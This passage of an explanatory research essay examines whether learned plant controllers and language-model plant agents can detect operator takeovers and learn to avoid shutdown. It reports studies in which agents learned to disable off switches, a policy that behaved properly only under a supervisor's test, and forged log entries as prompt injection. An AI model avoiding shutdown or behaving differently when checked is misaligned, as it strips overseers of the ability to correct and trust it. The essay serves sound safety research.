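| 1 | 31% | 24% | 48% |
| 2 | 95% | 49% | 98% |
| 3 | 99.9% | Just under 50% | Over 99.9% |

After three mismatches, the policy could calculate a probability close to 1 that its commands are not taking effect, but the probability that an operator is responsible would be no higher than one half. More data of the same kind cannot help, because both explanations predict them equally well.

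The 50% figure assumes that the two conditions are equally likely at the start. If takeovers were ten times as common as stuck valves, the limit would be 91%. But the policy would then be relying on how often each event happens, and would favour the takeover explanation just as strongly when the valve had stuck. A policy trained in simulation would learn the frequencies its engineers had chosen, which might be wrong for the plant.

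The state of real equipment can be hard to read, for people as well as programs. Rosemount's manual describes a mode called Local Override, which sounds like a human decision, but a block also enters it when its automatic response to a fault is active. The valve manufacturer SAMSON lists holding the last position among the actions its positioner can take after a fault, and from a readback alone this would look the same as an operator leaving the valve where it was. Control's *A complex DCS quandary* recounts how a temperature reading went off the scale during a busy start-up and the controller ended up in manual without anyone noticing, holding enough fuel flow to keep a fired heater's temperature rising.

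Routine automation can also switch a controller to manual. Levine's *Control System Applications* (2018) advises switching an acidity controller to manual whenever its feed pump stops, so that its integral term does not wind up. A policy that treated every switch to manual as an operator's takeover would be wrong in these cases.

### Signals that separate the explanations

The 50% limit applies to a policy that receives only a record of matches and mismatches. The readback also shows the valve's position. A stuck valve stays in one place, so if the valve moves to new positions that don't follow the policy's commands, something else must be moving it. An operator who sets the valve once and leaves it there would still be hard to distinguish from a fault.

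Instruments on the valve can resolve that case. A positioner moves the valve stem to the commanded position. Emerson (2015) describes one that reports the actual stem position, the input signal and the air pressure supplied to the actuator. If the input signal matches the policy's command and the pressure changes but the stem does not move, the valve has probably stuck. If the input signal differs from the policy's command, the positioner is receiving its command from somewhere else.

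In the tank example, manual control and a stuck valve each have a probability of 49% after two mismatches. If the positioner's input differs from the policy's command 95% of the time under manual control and 1% of the time otherwise, observing one such difference would raise the probability of manual control to about 99%.

That "somewhere else" might still be a program, because a fail-safe routine or a valve cap set by an engineer could also change the command on its way to the valve, and the calculation left both out. The two mode fields help distinguish a program's action from a person's. If the target mode remains remote cascade while the actual mode differs, the block has probably left its requested mode because of a fault, and NI recommends checking the block's error field for the cause. A target mode of manual suggests that somebody asked for manual control, but it is not conclusive.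 Flowserve's *Fail-safe handling, Ao block parameter list* describes an option that changes the target mode to manual after a fail-safe event and leaves it there until someone changes it back. A timestamped log of operators' actions at the console would be better evidence of a human decision than any of these, if an engineer made it an input to the policy.

### Why memory matters

The tank calculation requires memory for two steps. The policy must remember its previous command to compare it with the readback, so a policy that receives only the current temperature and readback can't find a mismatch. An engineer could supply the difference as an input, but the policy would still have to remember the first mismatch to benefit from the second. Without memory, it would treat every mismatch as the first and never get above 31%, or 24% with stuck valves included.

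In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) treat a simulated formaldehyde plant as partially observable, so they give their learned controller a short history that pairs process variables with the expert actions that came before them. This gives the controller direct evidence of what a person has been doing to the plant, as well as the plant's response. In the same project, 47 participants dealt with plant upsets, and Abbas and colleagues report that logs of the process and of participants' interactions with the screens were relevant to predicting how well a person would cope. Those logs contain far more information about the operator than process variables do, so the result does not show that temperatures and flows alone would be enough.

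A policy that receives a mode signal needs less memory, because the signal's current value shows whether the loop is in manual. Memory would then matter mainly for patterns over time, such as whether takeovers have become more frequent.

### When one valve is out of reach

If an operator takes over the only valve a policy controls, the policy gains little from detecting the takeover, although doing so might help it resume smoothly, as in the MathWorks simulation.

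The situation changes if the policy keeps another valve. Suppose the tank policy also controls the inflow of cold liquid, which arrives at 20 °C, and that the tank settles at

$$T = 20 + 100\,\frac{u}{f},$$

where $u$ is the steam valve's opening and $f$ is the inflow as a fraction of its normal rate. With $u = 0.5$ and $f = 1$, the tank is at 70 °C. An operator now holds the steam valve at 0.4, and the temperature falls towards 60 °C. A policy that does not detect the takeover may keep asking for more steam, without effect. One that does detect it can cut the inflow to 0.8 and bring the tank back to 70 °C.

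Conventional controllers already make this kind of adjustment. *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg et al., 2011) lists, among a controller's objectives, controlling as many process variables as possible when a sensor or actuator is unavailable. At each step, the controller identifies which variables it can currently manipulate before calculating any moves. Industrial versions commonly treat a valve in manual as a known disturbance and calculate the remaining moves accordingly.

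In the tank example, the right response to a steam valve stuck at 0.4 is also to cut the inflow to 0.8. Training on such episodes would reward a policy for detecting that its steam command has no effect, but not for working out whether an operator or a fault is the cause. The distinction would matter if the simulator treated the two events in ways that called for different actions.

### Reasons and plans

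Even a policy that could reliably detect an operator's takeover would have little information about the reason for it. An operator testing a valve and one who distrusts the thermometer might both hold the valve at 0.4 for ten minutes. The readings would be the same, although the first operator will soon return the valve to the policy's control and the second may wait for a technician. Instruments can measure the effect of a switch that someone has already thrown, but the policy would have to predict an operator's intention from whatever prompted it.

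Poor control may prompt operators to take over from a controller. AIChE's *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* advises engineers to look for loops that operators continuously run in manual, because operators quickly lose patience with controllers that work badly. Months of frequent takeovers might therefore be evidence that a replacement is coming, though probably weak evidence. In a hypothetical case, managers replace 2% of controllers in any given month. Frequent takeovers precede 60% of replacements and occur in 15% of other months. A month of frequent takeovers raises the probability of replacement from 2% to only about 8%.

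Learning this relationship would also be difficult. A plant's records may contain hundreds of switches to manual, each followed by a return to automatic, so a controller can be trained on the readings before, during and after them. But any one controller is replaced only once, and the readings that follow go to its successor. Engineers could pool records from many plants or simulate thousands of replacements, but a simulator would include only the warning signs its designers had chosen.

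## The view that training can teach avoidance without any perception of shutdown

A policy can learn to avoid operator takeovers without receiving any signal of them, because training compares the rewards that follow different actions. If each takeover reduces reward, training will tend to favour actions that lead to fewer takeovers. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, make this point about robots with a kill switch. A robot that happens to lock a door during training, so that nobody can reach the switch, gets a longer trial and more reward. It "does not need to be aware of the big red button" for training to reinforce the habit.

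The independence argument leaves room for this, because it concerns only the prediction of particular stops.

### Cautious and hot running

In a constructed version of the heated tank, warmer liquid sells for more. The policy can run cautiously at 70 °C and earn 1 point a minute, or run hot at 80 °C and earn 1.2. Running hot worries the operators, and each minute of it carries a 5% chance that one of them permanently switches the valve to manual, after which the policy earns nothing. The policy's only input is the temperature, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

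Always running cautiously is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100.$$

Always running hot is worth $V$, where

$$V = 1.2 + 0.99 \times 0.95\,V, \qquad V = \frac{1.2}{0.0595} \approx 20.$$

A training method that counts the lost reward will therefore settle on cautious running. If the method instead values hot running as if the policy would always keep control, that value is $1.2/0.01 = 120$. The method then settles on hot running, and operators remove the finished policy after 20 minutes on average.

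Much rarer takeovers would have the same effect on a method that counts them. The two ways of running perform equally well when the chance of a takeover during hot running is about 0.2% a minute, or roughly one every eight hours.

The comparison also depends on the reward the simulator gives during a takeover. If the operator holds the tank at 70 °C and the simulator keeps giving the policy 1 point a minute, always running hot is worth about 103 points, slightly more than caution. Operators are just as likely to step in as before, but training no longer favors avoiding a takeover.

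### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the problem its standard formal treatment. It describes a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which is more important and earns more reward. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. These interruptions give the robot an unintended incentive to stay indoors.

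They model an interruption as a temporary change of policy. Let $\pi$ be the policy that is learning, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the behaviour that the operator imposes, and $I(h)$ a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the history $h$ calls for an interruption. The probability of each action $a$ is then

$$\theta_t\, I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1-\theta_t\, I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

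The factor $\theta_t$ starts below 1 and rises towards 1. Without it, an operator who always stepped in at a certain point would prevent the algorithm from ever trying its own actions there.

To test whether a policy is safely interruptible, let it run with interruptions until time $t$ and then stop interrupting. Let $V^{\pi}_t$ be the value of continuing with what the policy has learned, and $V^{*}_t$ the value of continuing with the best possible policy. The policy is safely interruptible if

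$$\lim_{t \to \infty}\,\bigl(V^{*}_t - V^{\pi}_t\bigr) = 0$$

whatever the operators' reasons for stepping in and whatever they do with the controls. In other words, the policy ends up acting as though nobody will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version, in which the gap only has to vanish on average, for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment.

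Here, "safely" means that operators can intervene without changing what the policy learns, not that the tank is safer. In the tank example, a safely interruptible policy runs hot, because running hot would be best if no one ever took over.

Two classic algorithms differ on this property. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward $r$ just received and the estimated value of the next state $s'$:

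$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

Here $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action that actually comes next. Suppose the tank is running hot and an operator shuts the steam valve. Sarsa's target contains the low value of a shut valve, so the estimate for hot running falls. Q-learning's target contains the value of the best valve position at that temperature, whatever the operator did, so the operator's choice doesn't lower the estimate for hot running.

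Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, drawing the next action in the target from the policy itself instead of using the one the operator imposed. The proofs assume a finite number of states and infinitely many visits to every combination of state and action. A neural network that controls a plant from continuous readings doesn't meet these conditions, so the theorems can suggest how it will behave but don't guarantee it.

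### Overrides as modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to more algorithms and to any kind of override. The usual model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$, transition probabilities $\mathcal{P}_S$, a reward function $\mathcal{R}$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. Langlois and Everitt add one more element and call the result a modified-action Markov decision process:

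$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}_S, \mathcal{P}_A, \mathcal{R}, \gamma).$$

The new element, $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, is the probability that action $a$ reaches the environment in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary process, this equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. If an engineer caps the steam valve at 0.6 and the policy outputs 0.8, then $\mathcal{P}_A(0.6 \mid \pi, s) = 1$. The same notation covers an operator's takeover, a worn actuator, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before allowing it to act.

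Langlois and Everitt compare four algorithms. Q-learning's target contains no term for the override, so given enough exploration it converges to the policy that would be best if every action went through unchanged. Virtual Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version of Sarsa, converges to the same policy because it takes the next action from the policy itself. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the environment executed, so later overrides lower its estimates. Evolution strategies test slightly altered policies, measure each one's total reward and keep the changes that help. They don't analyse individual steps, and anything that lowers the total, including an override, counts against a policy.

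A policy can adapt to overrides in two ways. It can steer towards states where overrides are rare, as when the tank policy keeps the tank cool. Langlois and Everitt call the pressure to do this an adversarial state incentive. It can also avoid requests that trigger overrides, for instance by requesting a valve opening of 0.6 if operators take over at anything higher. They call the pressure to do this an adversarial policy incentive. Evolution strategies have both incentives, but Empirical Sarsa has only the first, because it accounts for overrides at later steps but compares its current options as if none would be overridden.

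One of their experiments shows such adaptation in a very simple policy, a small table of action preferences. An agent does a task in simulation or in reality, and in either setting it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation and aborts the real task if the policy exploits the flaw there. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. The policy needed an input that distinguished simulation from reality, which a plant policy might not have. However, engineers rely on a similar check when they approve a controller by testing it in a digital twin.

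### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of interruption. An agent walks across a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point for every step. Its route passes through a cell that interrupts it half the time and holds it there until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the walk longer. An interrupted episode scores about −100, so an agent that takes the detour scores higher on average.

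Leike and colleagues trained two deep-learning agents. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly from the rewards it collects, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not, but this result required a small change to the code. When the interruption replaced Rainbow's move, the agent had to learn from the move the environment executed rather than the one it had proposed.

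Langlois and Everitt repeated the test with their four algorithms after adding a cell to the grid so that interruptions would not depend on the agent's history. They gave each agent a single integer that encoded its position and the state of the button but did not identify the button as an off switch.

They also used a second gridworld from the same collection, with a flask of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns the agent a few points but replaces most of its later moves with random ones. Here the designers want the agent to account for the change in its actions and avoid the whisky.

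| Algorithm | What training uses to value the next state | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from the policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that was executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing; they compare whole policies by total reward | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both tests. Those that ignored overrides left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while those that adapted disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. The result for virtual Sarsa is slightly less clear than the table suggests, because its tendency to disable the switch rose at the end of training and individual runs fluctuated between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate.

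The table counts against researchers' earlier explanation that the difference depends on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about the best policy, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still leaves the switch alone.

### Requested and executed actions

Q-learning can learn to prevent overrides in some set-ups. In Riedl and Harrison's experiment, a Q-learning agent earned 10 points for each step in a goal cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed a button that forced the agent away from the goal. Without interruptions, the agent earned 9,967 points a trial. When it was interrupted during training, it learned to walk to the button and disable it before going to the goal, and earned 9,945.

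This appears to contradict Orseau and Armstrong's theorem, probably because the forced moves entered the training data as consequences of the agent's own choices. The theorem requires the override to count as a different action, with its own consequences. The change that Leike and colleagues made to Rainbow served the same purpose.

In a plant simulator, whether a policy learns avoidance can depend on which valve position the training code records. Suppose an operator shuts the steam valve while the policy is requesting an opening of 0.7. If the code records 0.7, the data show an open valve followed by a cooling tank, and Q-learning lowers its estimate for opening the valve. If the code records the actual position, 0, the data correctly show that the tank cools when the valve is shut, which is not evidence against opening it. A valve readback could therefore help prevent avoidance if the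 training code uses it.

Recording the executed action is not always right. A policy that moves a valve too violently may wear it out, and engineers want training to account for that wear. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can sometimes train a policy to ignore an operator's override but still avoid damage, by recording the executed action for the override and the requested action for the damage. This works only when the change to the action depends on the action the policy requests, and not when a supervisor reacts to some wider feature of the policy.

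Riedl and Harrison propose a different remedy. When somebody presses the button, the agent's inputs and outputs switch to a simulation in which it keeps earning reward, while the person moves the real robot. The agent therefore loses no reward during training when it is interrupted, and in their grid it never disabled the button. A plant with a digital twin could do something similar during a takeover. The return to the real plant needs care, because when they removed the step that first brought the robot back to a rewarding position, the agent learned to disable the button in one variant of the grid.

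In another case in the experiment, closer to ordinary plant practice, the agent trained without interruptions and the person began pressing the button only afterwards. The agent's score fell to 5,655, but it never disabled the button, because no takeover had affected its training. A plant controller is in the same position if it trains in a simulator without takeovers and engineers then freeze its weights.

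### Episode endings and the sign of the reward

Many simulators end the episode when something goes wrong. If an operator's takeover ends the episode, even Q-learning with correctly recorded actions will learn to avoid it. There is no next state whose value could enter the target, so the target is just the last reward. In the tank, one minute of hot running followed by caution is then worth

$$1.2 + 0.99\,(0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 0) \approx 95,$$

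against 100 for caution throughout.

Engineers can avoid this by treating the takeover as an interruption in the recording. Training then still adds the estimated value of the last recorded state, as if the policy had kept running from there, so hot running is worth 120 again. A single flag in the simulator can determine whether a policy avoids or ignores takeovers.

In the tank example, ending the episode lowered the policy's return because the tank earned positive rewards. Leike and colleagues note that if shutdown means a return of 0, an agent can gain by preventing it when future reward is positive, or by seeking it when future reward is negative. Plant rewards are often negative, and the one Zhuo and colleagues used can never be positive.

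Suppose that running the tank cautiously loses 1 point a minute and running it hot loses 1.2, while a takeover still ends the episode with no further penalty. Always running cautiously is worth −100. Always running hot is worth about −20, because a takeover soon stops the losses. Training now favours hot running even though it loses more points every minute, so an observer might conclude that the policy wants to be switched off.

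Adding 2 points to every minute's reward reverses the preference. Caution then earns 1 point a minute and has a value of 100, while hot running earns 0.8 and has a value of about 13. If episodes never ended, the extra points would add 200 to every policy's value without changing their ranking. When some actions bring the end closer, the added constant determines whether the policy avoids takeovers or provokes them.

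*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) argues, without an experiment, that even an agent rewarded for steps towards its own shutdown may stay on to keep collecting the reward. In a constructed example, engineers want the tank policy to cool the tank before a planned stop. They give it 1 point for each minute between 40 and 50 °C and 20 points when the tank is cold and the run ends. Holding the tank at 45 °C indefinitely is worth 100 points, so the policy never finishes cooling it.

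### Tests on newer controllers

The off-switch experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used small grids. Many learned controllers now use newer algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and nobody appears to have published a test of whether PPO learns to avoid an operator's takeover. It probably would, because PPO makes an action more likely when the reward that follows exceeds a learned prediction, so a takeover that cuts off reward would make the actions before it less likely. A2C, which works on a similar principle, pressed the button. But theory doesn't settle the question, because Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, an early relative of PPO, on another problem, and it behaved differently from the other four algorithms they tested.

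The closest recent evidence from an industrial controller concerns a protective filter, a program that checks each command and replaces any that would break a rule. In *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*, Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to run a simulated power system for an isolated village, with a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators. The filter simulates the next nine minutes under pessimistic assumptions about wind and demand. If the policy's command to start or stop a generator could lead to a power shortage, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that avoids that risk.

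Nekoei and colleagues trained three versions of the policy:

- With the filter and no penalty for triggering it, the policy performed best.
- With the filter and a penalty each time it stepped in, the policy became more cautious and kept the generators on for longer.
- Without the filter but with a penalty for power shortages, the policy was also more cautious than the first.

In the second version, training did teach the policy to avoid overrides. Keeping a generator on uses more fuel but lowers the chance that the filter will override the policy. Nekoei and colleagues list the policy's inputs as the state of the equipment and forecasts of wind and demand. They list no separate signal for the filter, although a generator's state might sometimes reveal that the filter had changed a command.

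The experiment differs from an operator's takeover because the filter corrects one command at a time, the policy keeps earning reward afterwards, and the researchers deliberately added the penalty that produced the avoidance. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, draws the next action from the current policy, as virtual Sarsa does. However, the filter was part of the training environment, so the data presumably paired each requested command with the filtered result. Nekoei and colleagues also trained policies with PPO but reported only the soft actor-critic results, which were consistently better.

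### Learning from plant logs

Engineers can also train a policy from a plant's records, without a simulator, but they then have to decide what to do with the real takeovers in those records. Nobody appears to have published a test of how this choice affects avoidance, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias.

A hypothetical log of the tank over 100 hours of hot running shows how this could happen. In 90 of those hours nothing unusual happens and the tank earns 72 points an hour. In the other 10, the temperature climbs towards the trip limit and an operator takes over. Without the operator, the tank would have tripped and each of those hours would have scored −200. Hot running is therefore worth about 45 points an hour, less than the 60 earned by running cautiously. If engineers delete the interrupted hours, the average in the log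 is 72, and a policy trained on it will run hot.

Keeping those hours doesn't fully solve the problem, because the log records the operator's takeover but not the trip it prevented. A policy that learns from such a log to avoid takeovers may be learning about the danger that prompted them, since the takeovers are the log's only record of that danger.

Takeovers can also affect controllers that nobody has interrupted. This could matter at a plant such as Fadhili, where several learned controllers share a unit, if they kept learning in service. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents may learn from one another's interruptions as well as their own. Suppose one policy controls the tank's steam and another its inflow. When an operator holds the steam valve, the temperature drifts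 and the inflow policy loses reward. Training may then discourage the inflow settings that tended to precede the takeover.

An earlier version of the same work, El Mhamdi's *Can AIs learn to avoid human interruption?* (2017), shows that if agents can detect interruptions, leaving the affected observations out of training can make even agents that learn independently safely interruptible. In a plant, a recorded mode signal would identify many of those observations. The training code again needs this signal, but the finished policy does not have to receive it. Judging by the tank log, however, leaving out the wrong data can also remove evidence of danger.

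### Avoiding a reactor trip

Some policies learn to avoid a shutdown condition because the condition itself is dangerous. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues used PPO to train a controller for a simulated submarine reactor that has lost a coolant pump. The usual response is to drop the control rods, which stops the reactor and leaves the submarine without the reactor's power. The reactor can instead keep running at limited power while temperature differences keep the coolant moving.

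The simulated cooling system has two legs, each with four heaters that stand in for the reactor's heat. The policy receives seven numbers: the vessel's tilt and, for each leg, the current temperature and the two before it. It earns 1 point for every heater that is on and is penalized whenever the temperature reaches a limit.

The trained policy turned heaters off as the temperature approached the limit, and kept the temperature below it. The policy turned off more heaters when the simulated vessel tilted by 35 degrees and one leg warmed up, and still more when a heat exchanger failed. Montana and colleagues reproduced up to 97% of the policy's choices with a decision tree that used only the two current temperatures.

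In ordinary trip avoidance, the reward penalises high temperature and has no term for a trip, so training would have produced the same caution without the protective system. The policy for the hot-running tank, however, is cautious only because takeovers reduce its reward, and it would run the tank hot if engineers removed the takeovers and retrained it. Engineers can therefore test whether a policy's caution came from the stop by retraining it without the stop.

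How cautious a policy is near the limit is a poor guide to whether it perceives shutdown. Montana and colleagues also trained policies with errors in the temperature readings. The policy trained with random errors kept fewer heaters on near the limit than the one trained with carefully chosen errors, a difference that had nothing to do with shutdown.

### What operators may have intended

Defenders of learned controllers can reply that operators may have wanted to teach the policy to avoid the conditions in which they step in. An experienced operator who takes over whenever the tank runs hot probably has a reason. A policy that learns to run cooler has learned something useful about the plant from the operator's behaviour, much as a trainee would.

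Whether the reply succeeds depends largely on the reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward function. Under that assumption, the policy can learn nothing from interruptions about what its designers value, and any adaptation to them is a distortion. The warehouse robot should still fetch boxes, because that really is the more important task and rain doesn't change its importance. Similarly, if running the tank hot is truly worth 1.2 points a minute and operators take over only because they are testing valves that week, a policy that retreats to 70 °C loses a sixth of its reward for no good reason.

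Real plant rewards are often incomplete. Suppose that running hot gradually coats the steam coil with scale, and the engineers left this out of the reward. The figure of 1.2 is then too high, and the takeovers supply some of the missing information. An algorithm that ignores overrides would discard it, so engineers who choose one need another way to account for the scale, preferably in the reward.

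Planned stops raise another difficulty, because a controller should respond to them even if the reward is correct. Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that knows about a scheduled interruption to prepare its work without resisting the interruption, and they say that this may require a completely different solution. The tank's controller, for example, could finish a batch before the operators drain the tank.

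Even when operators have a good reason to step in, the policy may learn a different lesson from the one they intended. In another constructed case, scale forms above 75 °C and operators take over when an alarm sounds at 78 °C. The reward rises with temperature and includes no penalty for scale. A policy that adapts to takeovers would learn to hold the tank just below 78 °C, which would stop the takeovers but let scale keep forming on the coil.

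## The view that language-model plant agents are a different case

A language-model plant agent is a system in which a large language model reads plant data, often with text, and proposes control actions. The model's training text includes descriptions of people switching off machines, taking over from autopilots and replacing old software. A narrow controller can learn about stops only from its own training runs, if at all. The case for treating the two differently is that this prior knowledge lets the language model understand a sentence about a shutdown, which can convey information that a temperature reading can't.

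Take the manager who signs an order on Monday to replace the heated tank's controller on Friday. The order doesn't change the temperature, so the tank policy cannot detect it. Suppose instead that a language model runs the tank, and that its prompt (the text it receives before each decision) includes the operators' shift log. On Tuesday an operator writes in the log that a new controller will take over on Friday. In this constructed case, a replacement is due within a week on 1% of days. The log mentions one on 90% of those days and, through mix-ups, on 0.1% of the others. After one entry, the probability of a replacement is

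$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.001 \times 0.99} \approx 0.90.$$

In the earlier example, a month of frequent takeovers raised the probability of replacement from 2% to only about 8%. The log entry also includes a date and might include a reason.

An engineer could convert the log's text into numbers and feed them to the tank policy, but nothing in that policy's training would connect those numbers with a shutdown. The language model can make that connection without learning from an earlier replacement at this plant.

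### What goes into the prompt

The contents of the prompt decide how much of this advantage a real plant agent has. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write the prompt at time $t$ as

$$p_t = \Phi\bigl(x_t,\, f_t,\, R(\mathcal{K}, x_t, f_t),\, h_t\bigr).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the plant and $f_t$ is what the fault-detection software has found. $R$ retrieves the relevant parts of $\mathcal{K}$, a store of knowledge about the plant. $\Phi$ assembles everything into text. A separate program, the validator, checks each action the model proposes. If the validator rejects an action, it adds the reason to the feedback $h_t$ and the model tries again. When the permitted attempts run out, an engineered fallback takes control.

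The feedback $h_t$ is written notice of an override, and it can include the fact that the validator refused the command and the limit the command would have breached. The tank policy, by contrast, had to infer from mismatches that its commands were having no effect.

Vyas and colleagues warn that once a model reads plant text, someone could influence it by manipulating that text, an attack called prompt injection. A forged log entry about a replacement might change what a language-model agent does, but it would have no effect on the tank policy.

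### A distillation supervisor

Two systems from 2026 differ in how much text they give the language model. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tests the one that gives less, a supervisor for a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, a program puts the compositions of the two products, the manipulated variables, the running error and the feed conditions into a prompt. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the main tests, returns two composition targets and a short rationale. Fixed rules check the targets and can send them back up to twice. A conventional controller then moves the column towards the targets, so the model never sets a valve.

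Rosenthal compared this arrangement with the conventional controller, which used model predictive control, working alone towards fixed targets. The error was the gap between actual and desired composition, added up over time. When the column started away from its target, in conditions that the controller's linear model fitted poorly, adding the language model reduced the 95th-percentile error from 162.08 to 58.55. But it increased the error from 0.38 to 3.90 when the column was already on target and only had to stay there despite changes in the feed.

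One failure came from the wording of the prompt. In one operating state, after a 20% rise in feed flow, the model abandoned the specification in six of ten runs and followed the drifting composition as its new target. Rosenthal traces this to an instruction to minimise error, which could mean either holding the specification or tracking the plant. After Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction, the model held the specification in all ten runs. A comparable change to a narrow policy's behaviour would normally require changing its reward and retraining it.

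Rosenthal also built a safety gate, which resembles the protective filter in the microgrid experiment. The gate copies the simulated column, runs the copy forward for 30 minutes under the proposed targets and checks nine limits. If the copy breaches a limit, the gate blocks the proposed targets and sends the last accepted ones instead. In the operating state with the wandering target, the gate cut the median error from 6.40 to 0.49.

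The gate's behaviour at the column's normal operating point is more relevant to whether the language model could perceive an override. In three of the five test scenarios there, the gate blocked 11 of the model's 12 proposals in every run. From the second decision onwards, the model had no influence on the column and was effectively out of service, although the software kept calling it every five minutes.

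Rosenthal lists no signal of the gate's decisions among the model's inputs. If the prompt contained both the model's earlier proposals and the targets in force, the model could have compared them to detect blocked proposals. Otherwise, it would have been in the same position as a tank policy with no readback, whatever it had read about overrides in training. In one of the three scenarios, the comparison would have shown no difference, because every proposal that the gate blocked was identical to the target it sent instead. The same difficulty arises when an operator holds the steam valve exactly where the policy would have left it.

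### OperAItor

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) gives the model much more information. The simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. It has eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of duty and standby pumps, and 11 protective interlocks. When something breaks, the language model acts as an operator would. It can change a setpoint, cut the feed, start a standby pump or request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, but it cannot alter or bypass the interlocks.

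Other software prepares evidence before the model proposes anything. A statistical monitor compares 34 measurements and the outputs of the eight controllers with normal operation. A diagnosis step ranks the likely faults, and another step retrieves related facts from a knowledge graph, a network of 680 items and 1,157 relations that describes the plant's equipment, alarms, interlocks and known faults. A planner then writes a brief. The model receives all of this with a snapshot of the plant, and returns up to three commands and a justification.

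| | Distillation supervisor | OperAItor |
|---|---|---|
| Plant readings | Compositions, manipulated variables, feed conditions | Snapshot of the whole plant, with trends |
| Alarms and diagnosis | None listed | Active alarms, ranked fault hypotheses |
| Plant knowledge | None listed | Facts from the knowledge graph, a planning brief |
| Feedback on rejected proposals | From fixed rules | From the validator, where one is in use |
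| Output | Two targets and a rationale | Up to three commands and a justification |
| Notice of the agent's own retirement | None listed | None listed |

Some of OperAItor's inputs come close to the signals that would reveal an override. Its knowledge graph distinguishes between the command a controller requested, the command left after the interlocks acted, and what the equipment delivered. One validator requires a check that a loop is in automatic before the model changes the loop's setpoint. A narrow policy would have to learn from examples what such distinctions imply for its own moves, whereas OperAItor can describe them to the model in words.

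Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios. With no agent, 18 ended in a plant stop. In the main series, three of the four language models (GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) each reduced the number of stops to seven without a validator, and to between five and eight with one. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops without a validator, seven when fixed rules checked its proposals, and 15 when a second call to the same model judged them. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance.

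These stops are plant trips. Nobody in the experiment switched an agent off, and preventing trips was the agent's job, so the figures are no more evidence of self-preservation than a tank policy shutting its steam valve at 85 °C. The figures don't come from training on trips either, because Vyas and Mercangöz used existing language models.

The study also gives reason to doubt that a model will reliably act on information in its prompt. In one scenario the column's reflux drum was leaking, and the model, working without a validator, lowered the drum's level setpoint. This drained the drum faster, and the trip came after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 with no agent. Vyas and Mercangöz later took six scenarios that had gone badly and added information about the loops, an operating manual, and descriptions of how the process behaves. These additions did not consistently help. In several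 trials the models kept proposing more reflux while the drum was emptying, although the relevant facts were in the prompt. A model could likewise fail to use a sentence about a coming replacement.

### How models learned of a shutdown

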